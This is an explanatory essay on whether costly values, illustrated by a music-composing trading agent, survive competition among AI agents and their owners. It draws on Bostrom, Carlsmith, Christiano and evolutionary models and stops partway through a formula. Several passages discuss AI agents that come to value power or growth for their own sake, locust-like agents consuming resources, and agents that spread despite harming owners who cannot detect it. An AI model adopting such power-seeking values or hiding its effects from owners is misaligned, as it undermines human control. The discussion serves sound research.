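# Can costly, non-instrumental values survive competition among AI agents and their owners?

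## What the question asks and the ideas it needs

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps with little supervision. Some agents write software, while others deal with customers or buy and sell. Each agent has an owner, meaning the person, firm or state that deploys it and decides whether to keep, copy or replace it. Owners compete for customers, capital and computing power, and agents compete to be used by owners.

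People have long put effort into things that bring no competitive advantage, such as pictures nobody buys, rituals, or gifts to strangers. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and, more recently, Joe Carlsmith, in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, have argued that strong competition may eliminate such things, because whoever gives them up has more resources left for competing. Whether that must happen among AI agents and their owners depends partly on facts and partly on what we mean by a value, its holder and competition.

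Suppose an agent, the composer, trades shares for its owner and spends a tenth of its earnings on writing music nobody buys. An equally skilled rival, the plain trader, works in the same market and puts everything it earns back into trading.

### Ends and costs

A non-instrumental value is something an agent cares about for its own sake, and would still care about if it brought nothing else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains the idea through practical reasoning, in which a desire and a belief combine to produce a further desire. Someone who wants an espresso, and believes the best place to get one is the bar on Main Street, comes to want to go to Main Street. That last desire is instrumental. A chain of such desires can't run in a circle or go back forever, so some desires must arise without this kind of reasoning. Philosophers call these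 ultimate desires. They need not be selfish or concern anyone's welfare. The encyclopedia's examples include wanting great works of art to survive and wanting space exploration to continue.

Much of the older literature uses the term "intrinsic" value instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* defines this as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake", treating the two phrases as equivalent. *A Distinction in Value*, by Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, discusses a reason for separating them. Strictly, a thing has intrinsic value if its value depends on its internal properties, and final value if it is valuable as an end. Someone might treasure a manuscript as an end because of who wrote it, even though authorship is not an internal property of the manuscript. Competition affects what agents pursue as ends, whatever makes those ends valuable,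 so "non-instrumental" is the safer word.

A costly value is a non-instrumental value whose pursuit uses resources that a rival without it could reinvest. The composer's music is an example. Suppose the composer and the plain trader both earn 10 percent a year on their capital, but the composer spends part of that on music and so grows at only 9 percent. If they start level, the plain trader has about two and a half times the composer's capital after a hundred years, and nearly a hundred times as much after five hundred. Many non-instrumental values carry no such handicap. For example, an agent that loved accurate forecasting for its own sake would spend no more on it than a sensible rival would.

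*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) defines values as systematic preferences, the criteria by which someone consistently ranks some options above others. On that definition, the composer has a value if it keeps choosing to compose when composing brings it nothing. Heylighen distinguishes acquired preferences from inherent values, which grow out of a living thing's need to keep itself going or die. A language model has no such need, so in his terms it has only acquired preferences. This distinction matters a good deal for whether an AI system could suffer or crave power, but much less for whether its values survive competition. If the disposition to compose costs money and passes from an agent to its copies, competition affects it whether or not the agent has feelings about music.

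### Whose value it is

The music may be the agent's own value, set by its model weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how it responds) or its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before any task). An owner who dislikes the expense can then switch to the plain trader. The value may instead belong to the owner, a music lover who has told an indifferent agent to set aside a tenth for music. This owner has no reason to replace an agent that obeys, so competition affects the owner's capital instead, which grows more slowly than that of other owners. Or the music may be a norm among a group of agents who offer good terms only to fellow composers. An agent that stopped composing would lose its trading partners, even though it would no longer spend a tenth on music.

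Carlsmith draws a related distinction between labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. In his example, a parent hires a security guard to protect the children. The guard does the labour, the parent's care directs it, and the children are the things valued. The three are usually closely connected, because people mostly work on behalf of themselves and those they love, but Carlsmith thinks advanced AI will separate them. He expects biological human labour to be hopelessly uncompetitive for almost every kind of work at the limit of technology, and is impatient with the reply that everyone will still want human priests and poets.

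Human values may survive even if human labour cannot compete with AI. A human trader who loves music may be no match for software, but she can stop trading, hire the best agent available and spend a tenth of its profits on composition. To do this, she must own something. A person with only labour to sell could not direct any agent, and markets, as Carlsmith remarks, respond to preferences in proportion to the resources behind them. He also concedes that this division, in which a human supplies the aims and a machine supplies the effort, is "weird" and may not describe real minds, where aims and abilities shape each other. His larger worry is that, even if the division holds, the content of a value can still put whoever acts on it at a disadvantage.

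### What selection needs

Carlsmith declines to define competition but lists some marks of it: a search over rivals or strategies, scarcity, agents on both sides, results not decided by luck, and winnings that help the winner win again. Evolutionary theory has a more exact notion, selection, which the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out in three principles in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Selection requires that individuals differ from one another (variation), that different types survive and reproduce at different rates (unequal propagation), and that offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). Fitness is the rate at which a variant leaves copies or stays in use, relative to its rivals.

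None of this requires genes. Lewontin pointed out that a population would evolve just as well if offspring resembled their parents for cultural reasons. He also pointed out that selection doesn't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. The composer is in a similar position in a growing market. Its share of all capital falls towards zero, but its capital and its spending on music both grow by 9 percent a year. So a value's share of the world can shrink while its total amount grows indefinitely. A falling share leads to extinction only when there is also a fixed stock of customers or computing power, or an owner with room for only one agent.

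Dan Hendrycks applied the three conditions to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). AI systems vary in their algorithms, data and computing resources. Developers adapt new systems from old ones, and systems can learn from each other. Systems that are more accurate, cheaper or better at preserving themselves are more likely to replace the rest. The conditions apply differently to each possible holder of a value.

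| Holder of the value | What varies | Route of inheritance | Unequal propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Model weights, system prompts | Copying, with or without changes | Some versions run in more copies or win more of the market |
| The owner | The aims of people, firms and states | Heirs, successors, charters, imitation | Some owners gain capital and deploy more agents |
| A group of agents | Norms about how to act and whom to deal with | Newcomers learn the norm, or other groups take it up | Some groups grow, outlast others or absorb them |

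The conditions for selection are easy to create, at least among agents. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had twenty agents answer arithmetic questions for pay. The agents all ran on the same language model and differed only in their system prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters removed it, picked one of the five most profitable survivors, and had the model rewrite that survivor's prompt for a replacement. The agents had no memory, no feedback, and no information about the payment rule or the possibility of bankruptcy, so selection could act on them without their trying to win.

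In a version of the same experiment without selection, two randomly chosen agents left each round and random members of the population supplied their replacements. After 25 rounds, an average of fewer than seven of the twenty founding lines remained, and the largest accounted for about a third of all agents. This is drift, which is change through chance without any advantage. If composers vanished from a population of twenty traders, that alone would not prove that their music was the cause.

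Fitness also differs from usefulness. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) develops a model in which the number of descendants a program has, rather than its utility, determines the course of evolution. Average fitness in the model need not rise over time unless further conditions hold. For organisms, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* asks separately what gets copied, what interacts with the environment and who benefits, and the same distinctions help here. In the trading case, the weights and prompt get copied, the running agent interacts with the market, and the owner keeps the profit. An agent that is bad for its owner could still spread if owners found it hard to tell.

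Researchers disagree about how closely AI resembles a Darwinian population. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich argue against Hendrycks that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. An important difference is whether humans control the process, as breeders do, or leave it to an open ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, adopt this contrast from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. Evolutionary processes also differ in how inheritance works, and Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three of them mathematically. In Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed at birth, and a population can take arbitrarily long to adapt if the best behaviour starts out rare. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned, which removes that delay. In agent-directed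 evolution, each individual also generates variants of itself, tests them and keeps the best. This process is the fastest of the three if learning is effective enough.

Rapid self-modification could either end the composer's music or help preserve it. Agents that can rewrite themselves might quickly drop a habit that uses up resources. But Lo and Zhao also find that when agents test their variants against a target other than the one that makes them grow, more search only brings them to that target sooner, and selection on actual results may be slow to correct them. By this reasoning, an agent that judged its successors partly by their music would pass the music on quite efficiently.

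### Selection on individuals and on groups

Lewontin observed that if "population" replaces "individual" in the three principles, they describe how one population can gain ground on another. Selection can therefore act at several levels at once, and the levels can conflict. In the fungus *Aspergillus*, for example, a mutant particle inside the cell suppresses the normal kind and so spreads within each organism, but organisms left with only the mutant die. Selection among particles favours the mutant while selection among organisms opposes it, and the result is a balance.

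A norm of composing could be in the same position. Within a group of composing traders, any agent that quietly stops has a tenth more to reinvest. But if the shared norm somehow makes the whole group trade more reliably, the group may still outgrow groups without one. The outcome depends on how quickly quitting spreads within groups compared with how quickly groups replace each other. The group effect may be weak. Lewontin noted in 1970 that theories of selection above and below the individual were plentiful, but that direct evidence for them was almost entirely missing.

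### Why an agent holds a value, and why the value spreads

Parents typically love their children for the children's own sake, and this love is also very useful to the genes that help produce it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson used this case to separate two senses of altruism. Biologists call an act altruistic if it lowers the actor's own fitness and raises someone else's, while philosophers use the word for an ultimate desire for another's good. A devoted parent is an altruist in the philosophical sense but usually not in the biological one, because helping one's offspring generally raises one's own fitness. Behaviour alone doesn't establish motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism notes that a mother bear who risks her life for her cubs isn't necessarily acting for their sake.

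Heylighen's account of how evolution builds values explains why a value can easily be both useful and sincere. An animal spits out a bitter berry because it tastes bad, without calculating its chances of survival, and so avoids a poison that might have killed it. Inner preferences like this stand in for natural selection, and they work because the animal acts on them directly. A parent who calculated whether each sleepless night would help pass on their genes would probably be a worse parent.

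Learning can have the same result within one lifetime. Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz, whose work the encyclopedia also describes, argue that learning from reward can produce new ultimate desires, including desires for the good of others. They count such a desire as a form of altruism despite its selfish origin. Developers train language models partly by reward, so the composer may now compose without an audience because listeners once paid for its music and training strengthened whatever led it to compose.

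"Why does this agent compose?" and "why are there composing agents?" are thus separate questions. An agent may hold a value sincerely even if that value once brought an advantage. If the advantage disappears, individual agents may go on composing just as sincerely while fewer and fewer owners copy them. Competition threatens costly non-instrumental values, but it can also create other non-instrumental values, since, as Carlsmith notes, an agent that comes to value power or growth for its own sake may compete better as a result.

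### Four possible fates

A costly value, such as a trading agent's desire to compose music, may disappear if owners replace the agent with one that only trades, if the agent's market share shrinks until it dies out by chance, or if the agent edits itself to remove the desire.

It may instead survive because it is profitable. Clients may assume that an agent that composes is trustworthy, and bring it business worth more than the tenth it spends on music. The music then has a gross cost but no net cost. It remains non-instrumental as long as the agent would compose without the clients, but its survival in the population now depends on them.

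A value may also survive because selection is too weak to remove it. Suppose yearly returns typically swing by 20 percentage points either way, independently for each agent. A one-point gap in average growth would then take about three thousand years of results to show up reliably. With a thousand copies of each agent at work, it would take only three years, so selection can act on small differences much more effectively when agents are easy to copy. Direct spending is easier to detect, since an owner who reads the accounts will see a payment for music in the first month. The form of the value also affects how much growth is lost. In Lo and Zhao's model, members of a lineage choose between two actions, each of which succeeds only in certain conditions, and the lineage grows fastest when the share *f* choosing an action equals the probability *p* that it succeeds. Near that optimum, the growth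 lost is roughly (*f* − *p*)²/[2*p*(1 − *p*)]. With even odds, a taste that shifts choices by ten percentage points lowers growth by about 2 percent per generation, and a five-point shift lowers it by only half a percent. Values that affect only close decisions therefore slow growth much less than spending a fixed tenth of earnings does.

Finally, a deliberate rule may preserve the value. A regulator might require every trading agent to put a tenth of its earnings into the arts, so that no rival gains by abstaining. The rule has to bind the rivals, because an owner who imposes it only on herself is expressing her own value, which is still subject to competition among owners. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably need limits of this general kind, at least on agents that value growth and consumption above everything else. He also acknowledges that whoever can enforce such limits everywhere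 can also enforce stagnation or tyranny.

An observer who found composers still trading after fifty years could not tell from their survival alone which of these explanations was right, but changing the conditions would help. If the clients stopped caring about music and the composers then declined, the music had been bringing in enough business to cover its cost. If doubling the music's cost drove the composers out, selection had previously been too weak to remove them. If they disappeared soon after the regulator repealed its rule, the rule had been keeping them in business.

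## The argument that competition removes costly values

A composing trader loses about one percent a year to a rival that doesn't compose, even if nobody wishes it harm. Bostrom (2004) took the same reasoning much further in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He argued against what he called the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will keep producing richer minds and better lives because it has done so until now. He described two futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent things while everything people care about disappears.

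Both of Bostrom's futures start with mind uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software. The Mindless Outsourcers are uploads that buy skills instead of having them. An upload that can rent an arithmetic module doesn't need to know arithmetic, and the same goes for language and, eventually, for deciding how to live. Uploads that insist on doing things for themselves are less efficient and get outcompeted. The result could be a rich economy with no conscious beings to enjoy it. Bostrom allows that human-shaped minds might turn out to be the most efficient bundle of skills, but he sees no strong reason to expect it. In the other future, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers stay conscious but spend all their time on drudgery. Art, games and friendship came from dispositions that helped our ancestors survive, and Bostrom asks why anyone should be confident that those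 dispositions will always help survival.

Bostrom argues that people still have hobbies despite selection against costly values partly because our desires haven't caught up with our circumstances. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm whenever he could, but hardly anyone does. Average incomes have risen because economies have grown faster than populations, and human populations grow slowly because children take about a decade and a half to mature. Software doesn't need time to mature, so a population of uploads could double in days. Average income would then fall until few of them could afford to copy themselves.

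The blogger Scott Alexander gave the idea its best-known form in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which describes scenarios where people or animals are stuck in bad outcomes. In one, a few rats reach an island full of food, where they live easily and make art until there are as many rats as the island can feed. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food. Its members survive at a slightly higher rate than the other rats, and after some generations no rat makes art.

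### The premises

Written out for agents and their owners, the argument has six premises:

1. Some agents or owners hold a costly value and others don't, and variants without it keep appearing.
2. The value leaves its holders less to reinvest than their rivals have, and nothing it brings in makes up the difference.
3. Successors inherit the value, or the lack of it, from whoever they copy or descend from.
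4. The competition lasts long enough, among enough competitors, for the difference to outweigh luck.
5. No power above the competitors changes the terms.
6. Resources are limited, so a vanishing share ends up as nothing.

If all six conditions hold, the value dies out. Bostrom asserts only this if-then claim, and says there is no strong reason to think the future will or will not meet the conditions.

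Variation is hard to prevent. Bostrom points out that software can check its copies for errors, so random mutation need not be a problem. But learning, growth and new combinations of parts also create variants. Some people alive today would also happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. Deleting a line from a system prompt may be enough to create an AI trader that doesn't compose.

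Copying an AI agent also copies its values, but the argument may not even need this inheritance, because competitors can anticipate losing. Bostrom notes that powers which expect to lose if they continue their worthwhile activities may cut back before any rival overtakes them. An owner who has watched two music-loving competitors go bankrupt may remove the love of music from her own agents, and the value then disappears without further bankruptcies.

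The argument depends on nobody changing the terms of competition, but people could change them deliberately. Bostrom's remedy, a single world order with no outside competitors, is meant to do this.

In a growing market, the composer's share can shrink while the amount of music it makes increases, so competition would not necessarily make its music scarce. Bostrom considers the same possibility for what he calls eudaemonic agents, which keep their consciousness and their hobbies. He doubts that they could protect their property from richer neighbours indefinitely. Even if they could, he would call the outcome a disaster, because so many resources that might have supported good lives would go to something else. Someone who only wanted music to continue somewhere could accept that outcome.

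Bostrom also argues that the less efficient side might survive an open fight because intelligent agents, unlike plants, can make treaties. Some may be able to bind themselves permanently to an alliance, and a few eudaemonic agents might strike a good bargain with whichever coalition wins.

### How fast a small cost works

Suppose a value costs its holders a share *c* of what they would otherwise reinvest each round. The odds of holders against non-holders, meaning the holders' total resources divided by everyone else's, then shrink by a factor of (1 − *c*) every round. After *t* rounds the original odds have been multiplied by (1 − *c*)^*t*. From an even start, the holders' share of all resources falls as follows:

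| Cost per round | Share after 100 rounds | Share after 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 48% | 38% |
| 1% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.003% | practically nil |

The composer spends a tenth of its earnings but keeps its existing capital, so it carries forward 1.09 for every 1.10 that the plain trader carries forward, and its *c* is only about 0.9 percent.

A head start only delays the decline. If composers begin with 99 percent of all capital and *c* is 1 percent, they still hold half of it after 457 rounds, and from there they follow the same path as everyone else in the table. How many years this takes depends on how often owners reallocate capital. Five hundred rounds take five centuries if they do it once a year, and less than a year and a half if they do it daily.

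Mowshowitz rejects the assumption of steady, merciless competition behind such calculations. As *Moloch and multi-level selection* summarises his reply, perfect competition doesn't exist, changing conditions leave no fixed best strategy, and even profit-seeking corporations consist of people with human concerns. He also points out that the worst has not happened. These are fair objections to a constant *c*, but the result doesn't depend on *c* being constant. A cost that alternates between zero and 2 percent does almost exactly the same damage as a steady 1 percent. Changing conditions preserve the value only if it is sometimes an advantage, and a large enough one to offset the bad years. The point about corporations depends on people continuing to run them, which AI agents may change.

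### When luck outweighs the cost

The shares in the table assume that luck averages out. In a small population it doesn't, and a costly value can take over by drift. Population geneticists estimate the chance of this with a formula derived by Gustave Malécot and Motoo Kimura. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* gives a version that covers haploids, organisms with a single set of genes, which suits programs that copy themselves whole. If a type starts with a share *p* of a population of *N* and has a relative advantage *s* (negative for a disadvantage), the chance that it eventually takes over is

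(1 − e^(−2*Nsp*)) / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*)).

For a single carrier, *p* is 1/*N*, and the top line becomes 1 − e^(−2*s*). Take a 1 percent disadvantage in a population of 50. The top line is 1 − e^0.02, or −0.0202, and the bottom line is 1 − e, or −1.718, so the chance is about 0.012. A trait with no effect on fitness would have a chance of one in fifty, or 0.020. The handicap hardly shows. In larger populations it becomes decisive:

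| Population | One carrier, no cost | One carrier, 1% cost | Half are carriers, 1% cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.38 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.0004 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 4 in 100 billion | 0.00005 |

*Moran-type bounds for the fixation probability in a frequency-dependent Wright-Fisher model* (2016) proves that, in a standard model of reproduction, the chance that a disadvantaged type will take over the whole population falls exponentially as the population grows. Selection starts to outweigh luck when the advantage or disadvantage is about 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the population size, according to Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026) in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*. For a 1 percent disadvantage, this happens at a population of about fifty.

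Drift, however, protects a costly value poorly. It removes values as readily as it keeps them, and in a population of fifty, even a value that carries no disadvantage disappears 98 times out of 100 if only one agent starts with it. Drift mostly slows the takeover by agents without the costly value. By the same formula, a single plain trader in a population of 1,000 composers has only about a 2 percent chance of founding a line that replaces them all. The first few dozen plain traders may therefore fail, but if the population keeps producing them, one will eventually succeed.

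*N* is the effective population size, which can be far below the number of individuals. If owners choose among three models, a million running copies may behave more like a population of three, and one developer's taste in music could influence the population for a long time. The formula also assumes that the population's size stays constant. Joshi and colleagues show that a beneficial type's chances can change substantially when the mix of types affects how large the population grows. *From Bad to Good* notes that the formula also assumes a line doesn't change further before it takes over or dies out, an assumption that agents that rewrite themselves would constantly break.

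### Whether the value can earn its keep

The argument so far has assumed a net cost, but the music might attract clients, as a peacock's tail attracts mates. Biologists explain the tail as a costly signal, an act or ornament that is credible because it would do more harm than good to anyone who lacks the quality it shows. A sickly peacock, for example, couldn't sustain such a tail. Bostrom considers whether play, art or even consciousness might survive as costly signals, and gives three reasons not to count on it.

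Software can reproduce without attracting mates, which is the purpose of many extravagant displays in nature, but it could have other reasons for display. Bostrom's own list of what displays can reveal includes wealth and the quality of one's allies, and an agent that copies itself still needs customers and partners.

His point about auditing is more damaging. Lenders already prefer bank statements to Rolex watches as evidence of wealth, and future agents may be able to have an auditor inspect them directly. An audit is also hard to fake, but an honest agent can pass one cheaply. If an audit costs a tenth as much as the composer's music and persuades the same clients, the audited trader avoids most of the composer's expense. The music would then be commercially useful only where it gives clients evidence that they can't get from an audit.

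Finally, a display may survive competition and still be worthless. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying vast amounts of wealth. Bostrom wonders whether future signals would be more like a nightingale's song or a toad's croak. On the narrower question of whether costly values survive, a worthless display would count as much as a valuable one, provided someone performed it for its own sake.

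People who love music could also pay for it, whatever the agents want. Bostrom doubts that this would be enough, partly because the long-term survival of such values is a public good. A million people may each want composers to exist in the distant future, but each knows that her own contribution would make almost no difference, so she spends her money on something else.

### Races that everyone would like to stop

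Countries that fear each other build up arsenals, although all of them would rather have smaller ones and spend the difference elsewhere. Carlsmith calls this a negative-sum dynamic, in which competition leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. His more exotic example is a race to colonise the universe in which each party uses up huge amounts of resources to arrive first. In principle, the parties could foresee the waste and coordinate to stop it by making credible commitments. Carlsmith admits that this is hard in practice, but at least none of them wants the waste, and better technology may make commitments easier to verify.

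He thinks Alexander's essay fails to separate races like these from a harder problem, in which good values lose even though no resources go to waste. The island rats could be an example of either. If they all love art and compete only because the others do, a treaty limiting their numbers would benefit all of them. If the foraging sect has no interest in art, it would gain nothing from a treaty that protects art.

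### Reinvest now, enjoy later

A simple reply to the harder problem is that a composer can keep up with the plain trader by doing exactly what the trader does and writing the music afterwards. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) put the general idea in terms of humans and AI systems that don't share their aims. The assumption is that whatever strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that would gain them about as much flexible influence. Carlsmith illustrates this with a utilitarian competing against a machine that wants only paperclips. They behave identically until the very end, when the utilitarian makes happiness and the machine makes paperclips.

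An agent can spend much more on what it values if it invests first. Suppose two composers each start with one unit of capital and earn 10 percent a year. One spends a tenth of its earnings on music every year, and after a century it has spent 614 units and has 5,529 left. The other spends nothing and has 13,781. It can then spend 8,252 units on music, more than thirteen times as much, and still have as much capital left as the first. An agent that cared only about the total amount of music would therefore wait, and its value would cost it no capital in the meantime.

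But if the competition never ends, the day for spending may never come, and a composer that always waits one more year is indistinguishable from a plain trader. Some things an agent values can't be postponed at all, such as keeping a weekly ritual or relieving today's suffering. Christiano accepts that people who care less than average about the long term will have less influence over it, though he regards this as a one-time loss that needn't compound.

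Agents that wait to act on a value must also keep it while they wait. Bostrom warns that even occasional lapses, in which agents lose their old preferences or have successors without them, would add up unless equally many agents gained those preferences. If one holder in a thousand loses the value each round and nobody regains it, only about 61 percent still hold it after 500 rounds, even if holding it brings no competitive disadvantage.

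Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, questioned whether strategy-stealing is possible. He argued that people make mistakes, so an assistant that defers to its user's short-term wishes would inherit the user's errors. People may also be unable to understand, and therefore to copy, a rival AI's subtle plan. Christiano replied that he meant broad wishes that leave the planning to the AI, such as gaining influence the user can use later. Wei Dai thought this stretched the word "short-term", and that nobody should treat successful strategy-stealing as the default without a detailed account of how it would work.

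### Locust-like values

Carlsmith's worry about the content of values remains even if people can give AI systems any aim at no extra cost. His main example of a dangerous rival is an agent with locust-like values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible.

Such an agent, a locust, might race a composer from galaxy to galaxy. The locust burns everything in each one to travel 1 percent faster to the next. The composer has been saving galaxies for music. If it burns them too, it keeps pace but has nothing left to compose with, and if it doesn't, it falls behind. A paperclip maximiser in the locust's place would face the same choice as the composer and would gladly agree to a truce. The locust has no reason to agree because it wants to burn galaxies, so coordination, which can end an arms race between ordinary rivals, doesn't help here.

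How much this matters depends on whether burning resources increases speed or military strength, and whether attackers can take what others have saved. Nobody knows the relevant physics well. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at perhaps 80 percent, and guessed that leaving locusts completely alone would lose about a fifth of the future's expected value. Carlsmith is less confident that defence will win than the people who tell him it will.

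Carlsmith also calls his choice of example "a little cheat-sy". He could pick the winner from all possible values, and actual competition may never produce anything like it. There may also be no single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. When a questioner said that the world was more likely to contain half-locusts, Carlsmith answered that competition would still push towards valuing power for its own sake.

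Carlsmith gives other ways for strategy-stealing to fail. A good agent may refuse to lie, cheat or steal. The winning strategy may itself involve suffering or tyranny, so using it would defeat the purpose. Carlsmith thinks a century of success for liberal societies is only weak evidence against this. People with good values may have frail human bodies to protect. They may also spend resources on making sure their successors share their values, while rivals don't care what their successors want. Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others. Agents that don't stop to reflect may move faster than those that do, even if they would regret the results on reflection.

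Bad agents can have these handicaps too, such as scruples or something fragile to protect, and Carlsmith concedes that good agents are at no disadvantage against such rivals. But a single competitor without the handicaps puts pressure on all the others, and most of the handicaps on his list can't be postponed. For example, an agent that lies for a hundred years so that it can be honest afterwards has not kept its commitment to honesty.

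### Competition as a source of values

The AI researcher Beren Millidge objected to the argument that competition removes costly values in a keynote in San Diego in December 2025, using plankton as a counterexample. Plankton face very harsh competition in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet a great many species coexist and no super-plankton has replaced the rest. Energy used for one ability isn't available for another, which favors specialists, and each species creates openings for others. When one type becomes common, its rivals evolve to counter it and its advantage shrinks, a process biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

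He argues that human values came out of the same process. Friendship and love hold groups together, and groups outcompete loners. Anger leads people to punish cheats, and curiosity and play are ways of exploring. He gives less credit than Alexander's readers do to slack, the room to depart from the best strategy and still survive, because he thinks it mostly produces random drift towards things nobody values. He expects AI agents to discover cooperation too, under conditions such as roughly equal power.

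If Millidge is right about where these values came from, they weren't costly on balance when they evolved, so the premise about net cost is false for them. This is a limit on the argument, but the argument still applies to values whose benefits no longer outweigh their costs, or never did. Diversity doesn't protect any particular value either. Many species of plankton coexist in the sea, but each survives because its traits benefit it on balance.

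The historical record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because any creatures who ask whether competition produces love and curiosity must come from a lineage in which it did. As Bostrom pointed out in 2004, even if life on 99.9 percent of planets died out before anyone could think about it, the thinkers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken run of success.

Several people who commented on Millidge's talk accepted that machines might develop trust, reputations and alliances, but saw no reason why these should include humans. One compared such machines to corporations, whose ability to make agreements and concern for their reputations are useful. But the commenter doesn't care about a company for its own sake and would regard a world of nothing but companies as dead. Another distinguished caring about a friend from having worked out that friendly behaviour is useful.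 An agent that was friendly only out of useful habit would drop its friends once the habit stopped being useful, just as a person might switch to a better appointment calendar. A reply retreated to the more modest claim that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but that the cooperation it favours need not involve humans. A further commenter observed that this goodness arose among humans of similar power, and that our treatment of other animals is a discouraging precedent.

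## Models in which a costly value persists

The composer loses to the plain trader only if its music brings in less than it costs. Economists, biologists and anthropologists have built models in which a costly practice survives because of how others respond to it. Others may trust people who bear the cost, copy their beliefs, offer them better terms or punish anyone who stops. Costly traits, mostly in art and ornament, can also persist through runaway mate choice or as by-products of useful abilities. If a value survives only because it benefits its holder, anything that provides the same benefit at a lower cost could displace it.

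### Costly signals

Suppose villagers lend money and tools to anyone they trust, and help look after their children. This trust is worth 10 to a committed member, who will live there for years, but only 3 to a free-rider, who plans to take what he can and leave. Nobody can tell the two apart. If the villagers trust whoever performs a ritual that costs 5, a committed member who performs it gains a net 5, while a free-rider who performs it loses 2. So only committed members perform it, and the villagers are right to trust them. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, in which different types act differently and nobody would gain by changing only their own behavior. Any cost between 3 and 10 would work here, because below 3 the free-rider would also perform the ritual, and above 10 even the committed member would not.

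In the classic models of costly signalling, which the economist Michael Spence and the biologist Amotz Zahavi developed in the 1970s, the signal costs more for those who lack the quality being signalled. Taking a hard degree alongside a full-time job, for example, is a strain for anyone, but much more so for lazy people. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich objected that this fits religion badly, because a believer and an unbeliever who each give away a goat bear the same cost. In *Explaining costly religious practices*, Brusse, Handfield and Zollman (2022) reply that a difference in benefits works as well as a difference in costs. The signal works as long as its benefits exceed its costs for people with the quality but not for people without it.

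Honest signallers may therefore bear almost no cost. Brusse and his co-authors give the example of a gang tattoo, which does a loyal member no harm but will get him killed if he tries to join a rival gang. Only men who mean to stay will want one. In the village, a mark that cost members 0.1 if they stayed and 8 if they left would give the committed member 9.9 instead of 5, and the threat of the larger cost would still keep the free-rider out. Where both sides want the same thing, even the threat is unnecessary. A driver and a pedestrian who both want to avoid a collision can settle who goes first with a wave.

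A costly ritual can also persist after it stops showing who is a free-rider. If the villagers' trust becomes worth 6 to free-riders, they too will perform a ritual that costs 5. Everyone then keeps performing it, because anyone who stops still loses the villagers' trust. This is a pooling equilibrium, which Brusse and colleagues consider less stable than a separating one because the villagers would lose nothing by ignoring the ritual.

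None of this requires anyone to value the ritual for its own sake. A church collection could separate the committed from the uncommitted even if no one in the congregation believed in God. Belief may still help keep free-riders out. Kundtová Klocová, Kundt and colleagues (2025), in *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius*, propose that believers count benefits, such as miraculous healing, that free-riders don't. But suppose trust brings both groups a material gain of 10. The ritual must then cost more than 10 to deter free-riders, so believers who perform it end up materially poorer than people who stay away. They may think it worth the money, but being poorer still puts them at a disadvantage in competition. A signal offsets its own cost only where the material gains or costs differ between the two groups, as 10 and 3 do.

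### The substitution problem

Bostrom's point about audits applies to the village too. Suppose someone invents a background check that costs 1 and that free-riders always fail. A committed member who takes the check instead of performing the ritual keeps 9 instead of 5. The first member to switch may get nothing, because the villagers are still looking for the ritual. But a villager who accepts either the check or the ritual takes no extra risk and gains the business of everyone who would rather pay 1 than 5. Once most villagers accept the check, the ritual gives members no benefit that they couldn't get from the check.

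A member who loves the ritual can take the check and still perform the ritual. He then keeps 4 while his neighbours keep 9, so his love of ritual is again a plain costly value. Signalling protected only the function of telling committed members from uncommitted ones, not the expense or the ritual itself, and the check now performs that function at lower cost.

A test that takes fewer resources doesn't always reveal the same quality. A check of a man's past debts, for example, may show that he repays what he owes but not whether he would stay through a famine.

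### Credibility-enhancing displays

A credibility-enhancing display is a costly act that convinces observers the actor believes what he professes, so that they copy both the belief and the act. For example, you will more readily believe a stranger who says blue mushrooms are safe to eat if she eats one. Henrich built a theory of costly ritual on this observation in 2009.

In Henrich's model, people tend to adopt common beliefs and practices, and those of people who look successful. They are also more likely to adopt a belief from someone who acts on it. Once they hold the belief, the practice seems less of a burden because they see a reason for it. For example, a churchgoer who puts money in the plate convinces his neighbours that he expects a reward in heaven. They begin to expect one themselves, start giving, and convince others in turn.

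Provided the practice isn't too expensive, the model has two stable states, one in which everyone holds the belief and follows the practice, and one in which nobody does. A tipping point separates them. A much simpler model than Henrich's behaves in a similar way. Suppose that each member of a new generation meets three people at random, and takes up the ritual and the belief behind it if at least two of the three perform it. Suppose also that the expense forces 5 percent of performers to give up. If a share *x* of one generation performs, the share in the next is

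0.95 × (3*x*² − 2*x*³).

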